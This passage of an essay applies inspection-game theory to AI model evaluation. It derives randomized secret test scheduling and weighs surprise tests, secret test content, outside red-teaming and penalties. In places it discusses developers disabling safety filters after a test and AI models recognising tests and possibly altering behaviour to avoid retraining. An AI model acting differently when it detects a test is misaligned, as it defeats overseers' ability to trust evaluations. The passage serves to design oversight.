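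An evaluator should also announce the probability of a test but keep the date secret. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who credibly commits to a random schedule can get the other side to obey the rules for as long as an inspection remains.

### Choosing a time that nobody can predict

Some violations continue until someone finds them, as when a company switches off an expensive safety filter after passing a test. The inspector then wants to find the violation quickly. Suppose there is a full audit at the end of each year, the inspector can run one extra test during the year, and both are certain to find any violation under way.

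If the company knows the date of the extra test, the best date is the middle of the year. A violation that begins just after either check then lasts half a year. Any other date would make one of the two gaps between checks longer.

An inspector who keeps the date secret can do better by drawing it at random. Measure time x from 0 to 1 over the year, and let h(x) be the probability density of the test date. Consider a violator who could begin at time x or wait for a very short time Δ. Waiting shortens the violation by Δ. But there is a probability of h(x)Δ that the test takes place during the wait, in which case the violator avoids it and can continue until the end of the year, a gain of 1 − x. The violator has no reason to prefer either time if these effects balance:

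h(x)Δ(1 − x) = Δ, so h(x) = 1 / (1 − x)

The total probability must be 1. The integral of 1/(1 − x) from 0 to b is −ln(1 − b), which equals 1 when b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The inspector therefore never schedules the test after that point. For a violation that begins at time 0, the expected delay is the average test date:

∫ x/(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 − 1/e = 1/e, or about 0.37

Every other starting time up to 0.63 of a year gives the same expected delay. A violation that begins later is shorter, because the final audit is then less than 0.37 of a year away.

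In a calendar year, the extra test would happen by about 19 August, and the worst expected delay would be 134 days instead of 183. The inspector can pick the date by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and testing at time 1 − e^(−u) years. Making every date in the year equally likely would not help in the worst case, because a violation that began on 1 January would still last half a year on average.

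The result comes from Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), which also covers larger numbers of inspections. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002) extends the single-inspection case to tests that make mistakes. It also gives the violator's best strategy, which guarantees an expected delay of at least 1/e against a perfect test, so no other secret schedule improves on Diamond's. If there are no false alarms and the extra test detects a violation with probability d, the paper's formula for the worst expected delay simplifies to e^(−d). If the test date is known, Avenhaus's formula gives 1/(1 + d).

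| Detection probability of the extra test | Known date | Secret random date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Hiding the test date helps much more when the test has a high probability of detection. When that probability is 20%, hiding the date shortens the worst expected delay by less than 2%, so the inspector should improve the test first.

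Keeping test dates secret also reduces the penalty needed to deter violations. Suppose a year-long violation is worth $10 million to a company, and shorter ones are worth proportionately less. If there is one perfect extra test on a known date, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter the company. If the date is secret, Avenhaus's result implies that about $3.7 million is enough.

Nuclear inspectors have considered similar schemes. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu estimates that random, unannounced visits could save significant resources while still meeting targets for timeliness and detection.

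### Unannounced tests and unseen content

A developer knows about any test that requires it to hand over an unreleased model. Surprise tests are easier to run after release, when an outside evaluator can use the product through ordinary customer accounts on random dates. The developer then has no opportunity to turn on a stricter filter for the test or supply a specially prepared version.

A surprise test through an ordinary account gives the evaluator less access than an arranged test, which may include a version without safeguards or a look at the model's private reasoning. The arranged test may therefore detect more. Suppose it detects 80% of violations and a surprise test only 40%. The worst expected delay before detection is then 0.56 of a year with the arranged test and 0.67 with the surprise one. But if the company can suspend the violation during an arranged test, the detection probability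 drops to zero, the violation lasts all year, and the surprise test is better. An evaluator with enough money should do both.

Surprise tests also require trained staff to be available at short notice, although they may go months without a test to run. A two-week evaluation is hard to fit in if the date is random and those staff have other commitments.

Evaluators need to change the content of a re-test as well as its date. Volkswagen's software would have recognised the laboratory test on any day of the year. An AI model likewise responds to its input, so a familiar exam question lets it recognise the test whenever the test is run. The new tasks must be unknown to the developer and resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

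New test content takes considerable time and work. The EPA warned manufacturers that its additional tests could lengthen the process and add mileage to the test cars. With a hosted AI model, every task passes through the developer's computers, so the evaluator can't be sure that a task is still secret after one use. If an evaluator uses 250 tasks a quarter, and each takes an expert four hours to write and check, replacing them all takes 1,000 hours of expert work a quarter.

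New tasks make results harder to compare, because a higher score may only mean that the new tasks are easier. Repeating a few old tasks alongside the new ones gives some basis for comparison, though the old ones become less trustworthy with age. Keeping tasks secret also makes it harder for a developer to challenge a mistaken result. An evaluator could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer inspect the tasks, or by publishing them after retiring them.

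### Tests after new attacks, and continuous testing

A newly discovered attack can suddenly reduce the effort needed for a breach, even if the model hasn't changed, so it should trigger a test of every system with a similar defence. Suppose relevant attacks become public six times a year, at random times. A developer that tests once a quarter will take an average of six and a half weeks to find out whether a given attack works on its model. Testing after each discovery could cut that to a week or less, but would require six unscheduled tests a year.

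The new test should cover variations of the attack as well as the published version, since the first attacks on the bank processors quickly led to others. It also needs someone ready to fix the flaws it finds. Anderson writes that most attacks on computer networks at the time used flaws for which the vendor had already issued a fix. Quicker testing would have done little for those victims, because they had not installed the fix.

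Continuous outside testing goes further, because it can reveal attacks before anyone publishes them. It also draws on more varied skills and motives than a single team has. Anderson's analysis suggests that having many testers can make up for poor access. Even if outsiders were 100 times less efficient than a few dozen employees with full access, tens of thousands of them would soon contribute more testing. Outsiders also exposed Volkswagen, with a study of only three cars.

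Inviting thousands of people to attack a product creates work and risks for its developer. Someone must sort the useful reports from duplicates and false alarms, and more testing finds more flaws to repair. Testers also learn how to attack the system, and a working attack may be worth more to a criminal than the developer offers for reporting it. Littlewood and colleagues' password example shows that even unsuccessful attempts can be worth selling. The developer therefore needs to pay testers promptly and fix what they find, or it may train people who go on to attack the product for others.

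### When nobody pays a penalty

Without punishment, L is zero and g/(g + L) equals 1, so deterrence requires catching every violation. Anonymous attackers often face almost no punishment. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer has no inspector, and someone who loses an account on a hosted service may open another.

Attackers who adapt to re-testing may still give up if success costs more than it is worth. Suppose a breach is worth $10,000 to an attacker and costs $50,000 on average. A rational attacker won't try. If someone then publishes a method that costs $500, many attackers will try it. Tests should therefore track the cost of the cheapest known attack.

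Small penalties may deter a company very little. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard but, if caught, loses that saving and pays California's maximum fine of $1 million. The violation would be unprofitable only if detection were at least 91% likely. If the company could keep the saving, even certain detection would not deter it. Damage to its reputation could make the real loss much larger, but an evaluator would have to estimate that damage.

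An AI model that fails a test isn't fined, but its developer can retrain or withdraw it. It is unclear whether the model would change its behaviour to avoid this, and retraining may only teach it to recognise the test. Tests of a model should therefore aim to detect bad behaviour rather than rely on deterring it. Realistic, unfamiliar content still helps with detection. Diamond's timing result also holds without punishment, because it limits how long a violation lasts whatever the violator's motives, provided the test can detect the violation.

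Accidental faults call for a different schedule because nobody chooses when they begin. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time of year, a mid-year test that catches every fault leaves it undiscovered for an average of 0.25 years. Diamond's random schedule leaves it undiscovered for an average of 0.30 years, a fifth longer. A developer worried mainly about accidents should therefore space its tests evenly, and accept the longer delay of random testing only where someone could take advantage of knowing the test date.
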